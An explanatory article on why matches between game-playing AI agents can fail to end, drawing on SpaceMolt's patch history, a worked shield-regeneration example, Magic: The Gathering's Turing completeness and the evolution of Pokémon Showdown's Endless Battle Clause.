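# Endless matches and unbounded play on game servers open to AI agents: how they arise and how operators fix them

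## Game servers open to AI agents, and three ways play can fail to end

An agent-facing game server is an online game server with an interface designed for or open to programs as players. An agent is any program that chooses its own actions in the game, such as a script of fixed rules, a policy trained by machine learning, or a language model with tools for sending commands. The operator runs the server and can change its rules and code. Anyone else who plays there or connects an agent is an outside participant.

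Programs have long played online games, often against the rules. Servers that invite them have an unusual problem, because a program may carry on with a pointless fight that a person would quit. Much game design relies on the unwritten assumption that players will quit. Without that, play can fail to end in three ways: fights run forever, players collect the same reward repeatedly, and commands wait for an answer that never comes. The main documented cases come from two servers: SpaceMolt, a space game that opened in 2026 for AI agents only, and Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator for people that bot builders also use heavily.

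### SpaceMolt

SpaceMolt is a text-only game in which players mine, trade, fight and form factions in one shared galaxy. Ian Langworth, a software developer, built the first version over a weekend with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *SpaceMolt*, Langworth traced the idea to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had just appeared, and admitted to having read none of the game's 59,000 lines of source code. The code has since grown to around 480,000 lines, and no human on the team has read any of it, according to SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void*. An AI agent reads players' bug reports and drafts fixes, which a human releases. So the developers, like the players, often learn what a rule does by watching it in play.

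The server went live on 31 January 2026. SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) reports 1,663 registered players, a peak of more than 370 online at once, and 99 releases of the server in the first eighteen days. By 13 April, according to SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026), more than 4,700 players had registered and 1,100 to 1,400 were typically connected. These figures overstate the number of people involved, because many accounts were extra characters of the same owners, as the developers noted in March in SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026). SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes* (2026) list 1,929 releases up to version 0.736.0 of 29 November 2026, or more than six a day.

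Agents can connect to SpaceMolt in three ways. The game launched with only WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send a message at any time. Within days the team added the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a language model find and call outside tools, and then plain HTTP, the web's request-and-reply protocol. All three support the same roughly 250 commands. SpaceMolt's technical guide, *Connections & Sessions*, recommends MCP as the first choice. Agents play without images or buttons. They "read structured data and act on it", according to SpaceMolt's *The Site Got a Console. The Galaxy Got Bigger* (2026).

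### One command, from the agent to the server and back

The server is authoritative, meaning it alone holds the true state of the game. An agent can only send a request and wait for the server to determine the result, so it cannot simply declare that it has ore in its hold or that a fight is over.

Suppose a ship is at an asteroid belt and the agent's next step is to mine. The agent sends a message with the action, `mine`, and the session ID it received at login. The server first checks whether the command is allowed. If the session has lapsed, the server returns the error `session_invalid`. If the ship is still travelling, the reply is `in_transit`, with the number of seconds until it arrives. If the player already has a command waiting, the reply is `action_pending`, because each player may change the game only once per tick. A command that passes these checks joins the queue.

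A tick is one step of the server's clock, when the server resolves the queued actions together. In SpaceMolt, a tick comes roughly every ten seconds. At the next tick, the server carries out the mining, puts the ore in the hold and sends back the result. Over WebSocket, the agent has already received an acknowledgement marked `pending` and now gets a second message with the parts of the state that changed. Over HTTP and MCP, the original request stays open until the result is ready. The agent reads the result and picks another action. Commands that only read the state, such as `get_status`, skip the queue and return immediately.

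Some commands take much longer than one tick. A jump to a neighbouring star system lasts (7 − *s*) × 10 seconds for a ship of speed *s*, so a ship of speed 2 needs 50 seconds. Travel within a system can take several minutes. The ship keeps flying even if the agent stops waiting, so the guide tells client writers to check the ship's position before resending the command.

An attack has no fixed length. Under the combat rules in SpaceMolt's *Game Features*, a player picks a target once and the weapons fire on every tick without further orders. Shields absorb damage first, armour reduces what gets through, and the rest comes off the hull. The fight ends in destruction when a hull reaches zero, but shields also regenerate on every tick. A player can't end a fight by disconnecting, because the ship stays in space without a pilot for 30 ticks, about five minutes. This rule is meant to stop players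 from dodging defeat, but it also means that only the server's rules can end a fight.

The connection doesn't force play to end either. A session expires after 30 minutes without activity, but every request resets the timer, and sessions have no maximum length. An agent that keeps requesting its status can stay logged in indefinitely.

### Pokémon Showdown and poke-env

Play in Pokémon Showdown is organized into single battles, each of which is supposed to have a winner. The program simulates singles, doubles and triples battles from all nine generations of the Pokémon games. Two players each bring a team, choose a move or a switch every turn, and try to make all of the opponent's Pokémon faint. Guangcong Luo owns the project. Its package page, *pokemon-showdown*, links to a description of the client-server messages and an FAQ on making bots. The server is open source under the MIT licence,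 so anyone can run a private copy and read exactly how a battle ends. SpaceMolt publishes the code of its website and reference client but keeps its game server closed, so outsiders have to infer the rules from documentation, patch notes and play.

Many bot builders reach Showdown through poke-env, a Python library. The user starts a local server and writes one function, `choose_move`, which receives the current battle state and returns an order. The library includes a player that picks a random legal move each turn. Its tutorial then builds a better player that always uses the available move with the highest base power, and this player won 91 of 100 battles against the random one. It chooses by base power alone, without examining the opponent or recording whether the same move did any damage last turn.

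Showdown has a timer that limits how long players may take to choose, but a poke-env player doesn't start it unless the user asks, and the tutorial recommends it mainly for games against humans. That is sensible for programs that answer in milliseconds, and a timer of this kind wouldn't stop two bots that answer promptly from playing forever.

### What agents do differently

Agents don't get bored, which the SpaceMolt team advertises as a feature under the heading "Play Forever". Language models sometimes stop after completing the task as they interpret it, but owners have found ways to keep them playing. Langworth's most reliable method was a loop that repeatedly feeds a coding agent the same prompt. An agent may also be unable to notice that it is repeating itself, because what it learned in one session may not carry over to the next. One SpaceMolt character, GentleCorsair, posts nearly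 the same introduction to the forum every time it logs in. Agents also repeat themselves within a session. Gizmodo's *‘Players’ of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion* quotes an owner complaining of an AI that "repeats the same mistakes 5 times in a row".

How fast an agent can repeat an action depends on the server. In poke-env's tutorial, two players choosing moves at random on a local Showdown server finished 50 battles in 8.12 seconds when the battles ran one after another, and in 4.22 seconds when the library ran them in parallel. SpaceMolt's tick limits every player to one action every ten seconds, however fast the program is, but an agent that runs all day can still take 8,640 actions.

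Participants can get around the limit set by the tick by running more players. SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026) interviews a participant called Brocktree, who runs about 200 characters, some 160 of them miners. Another swarm, known as Kurarin, had more than 100 accounts. When its owner shut it down in the spring, the number of events across the galaxy fell by 56% overnight. A flaw that would matter little if one player exploited it can affect the entire economy when a swarm does.

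Agents also know the game only through the names, numbers and error messages that the server returns, and they tend to take these at face value. In the first version, the server issued each player a password but called it a "token". Most language models took the word in its usual technical sense, a credential that works by itself, and tried to log in without a username. Later, some jump commands succeeded on the server while the agent received a timeout error. Several agents wrote in their logs that they were trapped in hyperspace, though a human player would probably have suspected a fault.

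The cost of running a model does limit agents. A language model's provider charges by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, so every look at the state and every decision costs money. This probably discourages pointless repetition by a model that thinks about each step. But Brocktree advises newcomers that "scripts are cheaper than tokens", and the SpaceMolt team hears the same from nearly everyone who scales up. The model writes a script that repeats the action for almost no money, and the operator bears the cost of the traffic. At one point a single participant was using about half of the server's bandwidth for the month. In November the team began to refuse some repeated requests for the same unchanged data within one tick.

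### Three ways to fail to end

Some games are meant to be endless. SpaceMolt's galaxy, for example, is persistent, and nobody is supposed to win it. Endless play becomes a problem when something inside the game that should finish or run out does not.

**A match with no end.** The server resolves commands each tick and the state changes, but the game never reaches a terminal state, in which the match is over. The match may have no end at all, or it may be too long to finish in practice. On SpaceMolt's frontier, a fight with hostile machines could continue indefinitely and trap the player. Version 0.734.6, released on 26 November 2026, let players escape by destroying the machines that started the fight, then fleeing during a short window before the others could engage them again. The update did not add a time limit to the fight. Operators can also end the match itself with a fixed number of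 turns or, as SpaceMolt does elsewhere, with a stalemate rule that closes a battle after a set period without progress.

**A reward with no limit.** Each step finishes properly, but the total reward can grow forever. In a reward loop, a sequence of actions returns the player to the starting position with a profit, and the player can repeat it. A person might do this for an evening, but a swarm of scripts will continue until the operator notices. The server reports no error because each step is legal.

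**A command or session that never finishes.** Here the server loop itself breaks. Either the agent sends a command and gets no result, or the server enters a state in which it refuses every command that could get the player out, which is a lockout. On 28 November 2026 SpaceMolt fixed a stall that had stopped all queued actions from running. Because the server allowed only one command per tick and the old commands never ran, it rejected each new one as `action_pending` until a restart. The documentation tells agents to wait about ten seconds after this error and retry, so an agent following it could have kept retrying until the restart.

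### Bug, design flaw and exploit

Any of these failures can come from a mistake in the code or in the rules. A coding bug makes the program do something its author didn't intend. For example, the October entries in SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes* (2026) describe a bug that let players with no credits left make instant purchases. The fix was to make those purchases fail.

In a design flaw, the program does what its author meant, but the rule itself is poor. SpaceMolt's stations estimated prices from recent trades, and they counted trades between two characters with the same owner as independent evidence of value. The calculation was correct, but owners could sell goods between their own characters at any price. To fix this, the team had to decide which trades should count. It stopped using trades between characters with the same owner in price estimates, but kept them legal and did not reverse past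 ones.

An exploit is a player's use of flawed rules or code to gain something the operator did not intend to allow. In the spring of 2026, dozens of ships in the Kurarin swarm blew themselves up in coordinated waves, because a destroyed player came back with free ship modules. When the team closed that off, the swarm's owner had the characters kill one another for combat experience instead. The story comes from the March post, which the team wrote with Claude and published with a warning that it could not verify every anecdote, though the April post repeats the main points.

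Server operators can find it hard to tell an exploit from a broken script. In the weeks before 13 April, a group of accounts with names like myCrystalMiner1 repeatedly destroyed themselves and respawned, with 634 deaths in a single day, and then stopped. The developers could see every death but did not know whether the owner wanted the respawn rewards, was testing something, or was running faulty automation.

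## Why a fight between two agents can go on for ever

Agents don't tire, so a fight between two of them continues until the rules end it. A designer can often treat the match as a graph and work out on paper whether the rules will ever end it. Each point in the graph is a state, which contains everything the server needs to continue the match: positions, hulls, shields, ammunition and active effects. An arrow runs from one state to another if a single turn, including any dice rolls, can lead from the first to the second. A match is a path along these arrows, and an endless match is a path that never reaches a terminal state, meaning a state with no arrows out.

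### What forces a match to end

Computer scientists prove that a program stops by finding a ranking function, and the same method works for a match. A ranking function *f* gives each state a whole number, zero or more, that gets smaller on every turn, so *f*(*t*) < *f*(*s*) whenever an arrow leads from *s* to *t*. A match that starts in *s* can then last at most *f*(*s*) turns, because each turn lowers the number by at least one and it can't go below zero.

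Suppose two ships have 100 points of hull each, no repairs, and weapons that always hit for at least one point. Their total remaining hull is a ranking function, so the fight takes at most 200 turns. The total has to be a whole number, because if each shot removed half of the remaining hull, the hull would shrink forever without reaching zero.

Conversely, if each state leads to only finitely many others and no endless path exists, the game has a ranking function. This is the length of the longest match still possible from each state, a whole number that falls every turn. So if a game has finitely many next states at each turn but no ranking function, it has an endless path, though players may never take it.

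In SpaceMolt, neither hull damage nor ammunition is guaranteed to end a fight. Weapons often miss, and a miss doesn't damage the hull. Weapons that use ammunition lose some with every shot, but according to SpaceMolt's *Combat*, they just stop firing when empty, and lasers and beams need none. Until a release in July, pirate raiders that had run out of ammunition stayed in the fight, standing in the open and dealing no damage.

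Healing is a bigger problem, but only if the supply of healing items is unlimited. According to SpaceMolt's *Ships & Fitting*, players can use repair kits and shield cells during a battle. These restore hull or shield, but a ranking function still works if it also counts the kits. Suppose a ship has *H* points of hull and carries *k* kits, each restoring up to *h* points. Using a kit adds at most *h* to *H* and lowers *k* by one, so *H* + (*h* + 1)*k* still falls by at least one.

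Shield regeneration and remote armour repair modules have no such stock to run down. A remote armour repair module heals the most damaged ally in the fleet every tick without any command. SpaceMolt limits how well these repairs stack: a second repairer restores 65% as much as the first, a third 40% and a fourth 15%. Four together heal 2.2 times as much as one, and they can do it forever. Recycling an item also makes a finite stock endless, as when a Pokémon gets back a berry it has eaten and eats it again.

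Retreat also undoes progress. A damaged ship that escapes can repair itself and return, so its pursuer may never finish the fight. SpaceMolt's developers have tightened and then loosened the rules on retreat. In April they made pirates fight to the death, because their fleeing had made hunting them hardly worthwhile. In July they let pirates and other computer-controlled ships flee again if an opponent was hitting them from beyond the range of their own weapons. Before that change, such ships kept "absorbing free hits forever", and players could kill them from long range without risk.

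### Cycles, deadlocks and livelocks

In a cycle, the match returns to an earlier state and the same moves follow again. SpaceMolt's police got stuck in one in March. They kept pursuing players they had killed, found them in starter ships at their respawn points, and killed them again and again. The developers fixed it by making police stand down once their target is destroyed. The full state never recurred, because the clock and the death counts kept changing, so anyone looking for a cycle has to decide which parts of the state to ignore.

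In a deadlock, the match isn't over but no available move changes anything, usually because everyone is waiting for someone else. In July, SpaceMolt's developers found that a pirate raid that came home with one ship missing never counted as finished. The missing ship stayed where the others had abandoned it, and no new raid could start anywhere in the galaxy until the first one finished, so pirates had been unable to launch another since raiding went live. The fix sends stragglers home, with a fuel tanker if they can't make the trip, and keeps a returned raid from staying open indefinitely because a ship is still pinned in a fight.

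In a livelock, everyone keeps acting and the state keeps changing, but the match gets no closer to its end. For example, SpaceMolt warns hunters that a group too small for a big creature can do it no lasting damage, so the fight continues until the creature leaves or a draw is declared. Livelocks are harder to spot than deadlocks, where nothing moves, or cycles, where the same few states repeat in the same order. Shots land, shields drop and recover, and a log of any ten ticks looks like an ordinary fight.

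### A shield that outlasts the attacker

Under SpaceMolt's published combat numbers, two ships can end up in a livelock. A battle takes place on four concentric rings: Outer, Mid, Inner and, at the centre, Engaged. The "zone distance" between two ships is the sum of their distances from the centre. If the attacker has reached Engaged and the defender has stopped at Mid, two rings out, the zone distance is 2. The attacker can't reduce it by moving, because its own distance from the centre is already zero.

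In SpaceMolt, the base hit chance at zone distance 2 is 35%. A defender in the "brace" stance can't fire, but it takes only 25% of the damage and regenerates its shield at double speed.

The remaining values are assumptions, picked to keep the arithmetic simple:

- Both ships are equally fast, so speed doesn't alter the hit chance.
- The attacker fires every tick and never runs out of ammunition.
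- Each hit is worth 40 points before bracing, after any adjustment for the type of weapon.
- The defender has a 60-point shield that normally regains 3 points a tick.
- Armour plays no part, and damage lands before the shield regenerates.

A hit on the braced ship does 40 × 0.25 = 10 points of damage. With a 35% hit chance, the attacker does an average of 3.5 points of damage a tick, which is less than the 6 points the shield regains.

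Averages don't account for luck, however, and a long enough run of hits would still empty the shield. The shield's strength is a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance at each step. In a tick with a hit, the shield loses 10 points and regains 6, a net loss of 4. In a tick with a miss, it regains 6, up to the maximum of 60, so one miss undoes one and a half hits. Starting from a full shield, the attacker needs 14 hits in a row to empty it, which has a probability of 0.35¹⁴, or about one in 2.4 million. The hits needn't be consecutive, so the actual wait is shorter than this suggests, but still very long.

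To calculate it, let *T*(*s*) be the expected number of ticks until a hit empties a shield that now stands at *s* points. One tick passes, and then the walk continues from wherever the hit or miss has left it:

*T*(*s*) = 1 + 0.35 *T*(*s* − 4) + 0.65 *T*(min(*s* + 6, 60)), if *s* is more than 10

*T*(*s*) = 1 + 0.65 *T*(*s* + 6), if *s* is 10 or less

The second line is shorter because a hit on a shield that weak ends the count. The shield's value is always an even number from 8 to 60, which gives 27 equations in 27 unknowns. Solving them gives *T*(60) ≈ 359,000 ticks, or 41.5 days at ten seconds a tick. If the server instead combined damage and regeneration into one net change before checking whether the shield was empty, the wait would be about 1.27 million ticks, or 147 days.

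After breaking the shield, the attacker must still destroy the hull, and the shield begins to recover at once. A long enough run of hits will eventually come, so the probability that the fight never ends is zero, but the fight can still last too long to be acceptable to an operator.

The result depends heavily on the distance between the ships. With the other values unchanged:

| Zone distance | Hit chance | Average damage per tick | Average change in shield per tick | Expected time to empty the shield |
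|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 | −3 | about 18 ticks (3 minutes) |
| 1 | 65% | 6.5 | −0.5 | about 72 ticks (12 minutes) |
| 2 | 35% | 3.5 | +2.5 | about 359,000 ticks (41.5 days) |
| 3 | 15% | 1.5 | +4.5 | tens of thousands of years |

Both ships start a battle on the Outer ring, three steps from the centre. A defender that stays there and braces keeps the zone distance at 3 or more, whatever the attacker does.

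The size of the shield matters almost as much. Once regeneration outpaces damage, the expected time to break the shield grows exponentially with its size. At zone distance 2, every extra 10 points multiply that time by roughly 8.4, and a 70-point shield would hold for nearly a year. It is therefore easy to create such fights by accident, since a modest improvement to a shield can make a long fight endless in practice.

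A different attacker could win quickly. Average damage exceeds regeneration once each hit does more than about 69 points before bracing, or once a second attacker with the same weapon joins in. Void weapons ignore shields. SpaceMolt also declares a draw after 30 ticks without a kill, so this fight would last five minutes on the live server. Without that rule, two agents that kept to these tactics could fight for ever at these rates of damage and regeneration.

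The developers seem to have known that regeneration needed something to counter it. The 18 February release, which introduced rings, stances and automatic fire, also added modules that reduce an enemy's shield regeneration. But players have to buy and fit these modules, so a match can still go on for ever if nobody in the fight has one.

### Why an agent would keep such a fight going

The shield example assumes a defender that braces forever, which is often the best choice for a ship that is losing. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and an endless fight as 0, a player who would win a fight to the finish with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from it. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so stalling is better. An agent doesn't need to work this out to stall. It will do so if it has learned to avoid destruction or if its instructions tell it to keep the ship safe.

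SpaceMolt also gives defenders a reason to stall, because a ship keeps its cargo and modules while it survives but leaves a wreck that others can loot if it is destroyed. Stalling also helps because an ally may arrive or the attacker's owner may switch the program off. How long a ship can stall depends on its stance. Evading uses 5 units of fuel a tick, so a ship can't evade forever without refuelling, but SpaceMolt lists no fuel use for bracing.

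Two cautious agents may each make reasonable choices and never damage each other. A battle starts at zone distance 6, where only missiles and torpedoes can reach and the base hit chance is 5%. Moving closer improves both agents' aim equally, since both depend on the same distance. Neither agent moves if each waits for the other to advance, and neither can fire if both brace.

How often language models behave like this in combat is unclear. The nearest evidence is from a survival game, described in Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026). Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Olam Labs, which builds environments for AI agents, put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours and told them to "Build a thriving civilization". The agents stripped almost all the trees within reach of the starting point in 90 seconds, then spent the run in crowded shelters. They rationed food,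 issued permits and sent about 5,900 messages, but made little progress. This suggests that agents can settle into a defensive routine and stay there. However, food really was scarce and nobody was shooting at them, so it is weak evidence of how two armed agents would behave.

Some players want to leave a fight but can't. In SpaceMolt, escaping takes at least three ticks in the "flee" stance, during which the ship can't fire and takes full damage. A slower ship needs longer and may never get away without help. An enemy can also fit a warp disruptor, which stops the escape counter unless the fleeing ship carries enough stabilizers to cancel the disruptor. Disconnecting doesn't help, because the combat flag that keeps an abandoned ship in space renews every time the ship deals or receives damage.

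A fight can go on for ever when a trapped ship has a strong shield, because the attacker can't break through and the defender can't get out. The trapped player can end the fight only by destroying its own ship and leaving the cargo in the wreck, which an agent with orders to protect its cargo is unlikely to do.

An agent may not realize that it is trapped. On 2 September SpaceMolt let fast boarding ships intercept a fleeing target. The target's pilot could infer the interception only by ruling out other causes, which didn't work when several applied at once. The battle log showed little more than "a flee counter that never advances". A program that interprets such a counter as slow progress will keep fleeing. A release the next day made the game report the interception explicitly and name the ship responsible.

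### No general test, but a limit still works

For some games, no program can take the rules and the state of any match and determine whether the match will end. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) proves this for a card game that millions of people play.

The proof rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of what was predicted. Turing's argument used an idealized computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Churchill and colleagues built a Turing machine out of Magic cards.

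The tape is a row of creatures, each standing for one cell. A creature's type stands for the symbol in its cell, with an Elf as one symbol, a Rhino as another, and 18 in all. Its toughness, the damage needed to kill it, stands for its distance from the cell the machine is reading, and its colour shows which side of that cell it is on. The machine's rules are copies of cards that create one creature when another dies. Other cards can change the wording on these copies, so that one reads, in effect, "whenever an Elf dies, create a white Demon".

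A step of the computation then runs as follows:

1. One player, Alice, must cast a spell that weakens every creature by two points. This kills exactly one creature on the tape, the one at the reading position.
2. Its death sets off the matching rule card, which creates a new creature. The type of the new creature is the symbol to write, and its colour gives the direction in which to move.
3. Two more spells raise the toughness of the creatures on one side of the tape and lower it on the other, which amounts to moving the tape by one cell.

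Each step takes three or four of Alice's turns, depending on whether the machine changes its internal state. If the machine halts, the last new creature is blue, which completes the set of colours Alice needs for a card that wins her the game. Otherwise the match never ends, which is a draw under Magic's rules.

Neither player has any choices to make during all this, because other cards on the table force Alice to cast each spell and prevent both players from attacking. Even with every remaining move forced, predicting who wins would mean solving the halting problem. The set-up is also legal, and Churchill and colleagues give a 60-card deck for an established tournament format that could, with the right draw, assemble the machine on the first turn. The draw rule is little help to a referee, because a machine that never halts may go on reaching new states forever, and no general method can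 identify the machines that do.

The result is for one unusual game, but other results have followed. In *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), Alice can make real choices again. She enters one number on the tape each turn, and the machine then searches for a solution to an equation containing those numbers. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) applies the idea to a newer card game from Riot Games.

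Magic has no limit on the number of creatures or their toughness, and the construction needs that unlimited room to store its tape. Most games do have such limits. If every quantity in a match has a maximum, the number of states is finite, and a computer could in principle list them all and look for endless paths. In practice there are usually too many. A ship with up to 100 points of hull, up to 60 of shield, four possible rings and four stances can be in 98,576 different conditions, so two ships give almost ten billion combinations, without counting ammunition, cargo or modules. An operator who adds new rules several times a day would also have to repeat the search after each change.

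A server can stop any match without predicting how long it would run. It adds a counter to the game state, starts it at some number *N*, and subtracts one each turn. When the counter reaches zero, the server declares a result. The counter is a ranking function because it is a whole number that falls every turn and can't go below zero, so every match ends within *N* turns. This works even for the Magic machine. The limit will sometimes cut short a match that would have finished by itself, and the operator won't know when it has.

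Developers limit the length of battles without any proof that their games need it. SteamDB, a site that archives updates to games sold on Steam, has a developer's note about automatic battles that "could literally never end". The developer fixed this by stopping any battle that went 100 turns without an enemy minion dying and settling it with a duel between the two leaders.

However, a limit of 1,000 turns can't end a match if the first turn never finishes. The same update fixed an ability that could force a neighbouring minion to attack endlessly. If such a chain runs inside a single turn, a counter that changes only between turns will never reach the limit. A server that lets one action set off another must therefore limit the number of effects within a turn as well as the number of turns.

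## How Pokémon Showdown detects battles forced to be endless

Pokémon Showdown's Endless Battle Clause bans players from forcing a battle to go on forever. It began as a ban on one combination of moves, but players soon found others that had the same effect. After several fixes, the developers stopped listing combinations and wrote a check that runs after every turn, but players have found ways around that too. Much of the debate over the clause took place on Smogon, a forum whose members write the rules for many of Showdown's formats.

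### Healing an opponent so that it can't lose

A Pokémon has hit points (HP) and faints when they reach zero. It knows up to four moves, each with its own power points (PP), the number of times the Pokémon can use it. A Pokémon with no PP left can only Struggle, a weak attack that in most generations of the games also takes away a quarter of the user's maximum HP. Even two Pokémon that can't hurt each other won't normally fight forever, because one eventually runs out of PP and four Struggles make it faint.

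Hugendugen, in *Endless Battle Clause*, described a strategy that gets round this. Players call it "Funbro", after Slowbro, one of the few Pokémon that can use it:

1. Slowbro comes in against an opponent that can't knock it out in two hits. It uses Block, which stops the opponent from switching out.
2. Slowbro heals itself with Slack Off while the opponent uses up its PP. When one of Slowbro's own moves runs out, it eats a Leppa Berry, which restores ten PP to that move. It then uses Recycle to get the berry back.
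3. The opponent starts to Struggle. Slowbro keeps it alive with Heal Pulse, a move that heals another Pokémon, until the other player forfeits.

Heal Pulse restores half of the target's maximum HP, twice what the target loses by using Struggle, so Slowbro needs it only every other turn and can use Recycle and Slack Off on the others. Each berry restores ten PP and takes one use of Recycle to retrieve, so Slowbro never runs out of PP. The trapped player can't switch or win, and their Pokémon can't faint.

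### From banned movesets to a check during play

Hugendugen's announcement banned any moveset "capable of intentionally causing an endless battle". But the administrators wanted to leave other strategies alone, so at first they prohibited only the combination of Leppa Berry, Heal Pulse and Recycle on the same Pokémon.

Players soon pointed out two replacements for Heal Pulse. Mew could use Pain Split, which evens out the HP of the two Pokémon. Other Pokémon could use Fling to throw the berry at the opponent, restoring the opponent's PP so that it never had to Struggle. Hugendugen added both combinations to the ban, but players kept suggesting more. The administrators gave up on writing a precise rule and banned the Leppa Berry with either Recycle or Harvest, an ability that often brings back an eaten berry.

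This still applied to one Pokémon at a time, so players spread the pieces of a loop over a team. In *Ban Heal Pulse in singles?*, Zarel (the forum name of Guangcong Luo, Showdown's creator) reported that endless battles were still happening and proposed banning Heal Pulse outright. One reply described a loop that didn't use Heal Pulse. First, Durant uses Entrainment to pass its ability, Truant, to the opponent, which can then act only every other turn. If the opponent doesn't leave at once, Gothitelle comes in, traps it with the ability Shadow Tag, and uses Trick to swap items, which gives the opponent a Leppa Berry. Then Gothita, which also has Shadow Tag, takes the berry with another Trick. From then on, Gothita uses Protect when the opponent can act and Recycle when it can't. The team was legal because no Pokémon had started with both the berry and Recycle.

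Someone also ran a bot, PartyBot, that attempted a loop using Skill Swap, a move that exchanges two Pokémon's abilities. The strategy wins only if the opponent gives up first, which suits a bot.

Zarel's answer was to ban Heal Pulse, along with the Leppa Berry when combined with Trick or the equivalent move Switcheroo. Another participant wanted to ban the berry altogether, arguing that hardly anyone used it for anything else and that players would find loopholes in a narrower rule. Zarel was prepared to do that if necessary but didn't mind a complicated rule, expecting, too optimistically, that only players trying to cause an endless battle would run into it.

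In Balanced Hackmons, a format that allows combinations of moves and abilities impossible in the original games, a moderator enforced the rule by hand. According to *Ladder Balanced Hackmons*, an automatic rule would have ruined PP stalling, the legitimate tactic of making an opponent run out of moves. A participant there defined the offence as prolonging a match indefinitely when you could let it progress, or deliberately creating a position where neither player can make progress. A person watching the battle can judge intention, but few staff could force a win or a tie, and only two of them spent much time in that group of formats.

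### Confinement and the argument by induction

Zarel's next version checked what happened in the battle itself. It kept a count called confinement, and *Banning Leppa Berry* gives Zarel's argument that the count would catch every endless battle. On each turn, a Pokémon has three possibilities:

- It makes a move, which costs PP. Eventually it runs out and has to Struggle, and Struggling adds to its confinement.
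- It doesn't make a move, which adds to its confinement.
- It switches out, which also adds to its confinement.

A Pokémon that gains confinement must either lose HP or become "stale", the server's term for a Pokémon that may be part of an endless loop. If it keeps losing HP, it faints, and if it becomes stale, the clause eventually ends the battle.

Zarel described this as working "by induction". The argument is, in effect, that the battle has a ranking function made up of the remaining PP, the remaining HP and the amount of confinement the server will still allow. It fails if any of these can go back up without the server counting that as a warning sign.

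A player found such a case in the first generation of games, where subtracting one from zero PP gives 63. Suppose a Pokémon's only remaining move is Wrap, and the opponent has two Ghosts, Gengar and Haunter, which are immune to it. If the opponent switches when Wrap has no PP left, the game makes the Pokémon use Wrap again, and Wrap's PP jumps to 63. The opponent can keep switching between the Ghosts without taking damage or using PP, and the attacker never has to Struggle. The player who found this posted a replay of the jump, and Zarel changed the code so that the jump made a Pokémon stale.

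Another player objected that the same jump could occur in an honest battle, and that Wrap might miss and break the loop anyway. Someone replied that the clause would end the battle in a tie only if nobody was taking damage or using PP.

A battle that is certain to end can still last a very long time. At first, a Pokémon could avoid becoming stale by losing one HP every two turns, so one with 384 HP could last 768 turns. Zarel raised the minimum loss to 1% of maximum HP every two turns, which reduces this to about 200 turns.

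Slow use of PP was harder to prevent. Six Pokémon with four moves each, at 64 PP a move, have 1,536 PP in total. Zarel estimated that a player could limit an opponent to losing PP once every four turns without triggering confinement, and could perhaps double the battle's length by also switching every other turn. If both delays applied in full, the PP would last 12,288 turns, or about 34 hours at ten seconds a turn.

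The count also caused problems in ordinary play. In *Endless Battle Clause in GSC (and RBY/RSE)*, a developer called pre recalled that the clause could trigger just because paralysis or freezing had stopped a Pokémon from moving for several turns in a row. In *Update Endless Battle Clause*, a later discussion opened by Tea Guzzler, Zarel defended the old version's coverage, recalling that the confinement count had caught every loop that kept a Struggling opponent alive. But players found its exact boundaries hard to understand and sometimes set it off by accident while PP stalling, so Zarel asked pre to rewrite it.

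### What the server checks now

Confinement does not appear in the end-of-turn check in Showdown's code for the ninth generation of games, which began in November 2022. A Pokémon now becomes stale through a few specific events. Its staleness is external if an opponent caused it and internal otherwise. Tea Guzzler summarizes the events, and Pokémon Showdown's *Simulator Pokemon*, a file of code from the eighth generation, shows how the server classifies berries:

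| Event | Kind of staleness |
|---|---|
| An opponent heals the Pokémon with Heal Pulse or Floral Healing | External |
| An opponent changes its ability with Skill Swap or Entrainment | External, until it switches out |
| It eats a restorative berry that an opponent gave it with Trick or Switcheroo | External |
| It eats a restorative berry that it got back with Recycle or Harvest | Internal |

Showdown counts nine berries that restore HP or PP as restorative. A Pokémon doesn't become stale by eating the restorative berry it started the battle with. Giving one to an opponent is more suspicious, and according to a comment in the code, there are "very few non-malicious competitive reasons" to do it.

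At the end of each turn, the server adds one to the turn number and then goes through these steps:

1. In a first-generation battle, check whether either side can still make progress. If neither can, for example because every remaining Pokémon is frozen, declare a tie immediately.
2. If the turn number is 100 or less, let the battle continue.
3. If it has reached 1,000, declare a tie.
4. If the format doesn't use the Endless Battle Clause, or the battle is a free-for-all, let it continue.
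5. Check whether both sides have a stale Pokémon in play, with at least one of them externally stale. If not, let the battle continue.
6. Check whether both sides can switch to a Pokémon that isn't stale. If they can, let the battle continue.
7. Otherwise, end it. If exactly one team started with the means to keep restoring berries, that team loses. If both did, or neither, the battle is a tie.

For step 7, the server looks for a restorative berry together with the move Recycle or the ability Harvest or Pickup, all of which can retrieve used items. It checks the teams as they were at the start of the battle.

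This works well against Funbro. Heal Pulse makes the victim externally stale, the recycled berry makes Slowbro internally stale, and Block keeps the victim from switching. After 100 turns, the server ends the battle, and Slowbro's owner loses because their team brought both the berry and Recycle.

The result of the berry test can depend on the order of the team. The server checks each Pokémon in turn. Once the server finds Recycle, Harvest or Pickup, that finding carries over to later Pokémon, but the server checks for a held berry separately for each one. A team therefore counts as able to restore berries if a Pokémon with Recycle comes before one holding a restorative berry, but not if the order is reversed. Since Pokémon in play come first in the list, the order can change during a battle, and so could the result.

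The 100-turn wait has also drawn complaints. One player in Tea Guzzler's thread objected that it let people "kidnap randoms for 100 turns". Another replied that without the wait, the server would mistakenly end noticeably more honest battles.

### Loops it misses and battles it ends by mistake

The new check depends on particular events, so a long freeze no longer counts against either player. But a loop that avoids those events can continue past turn 100.

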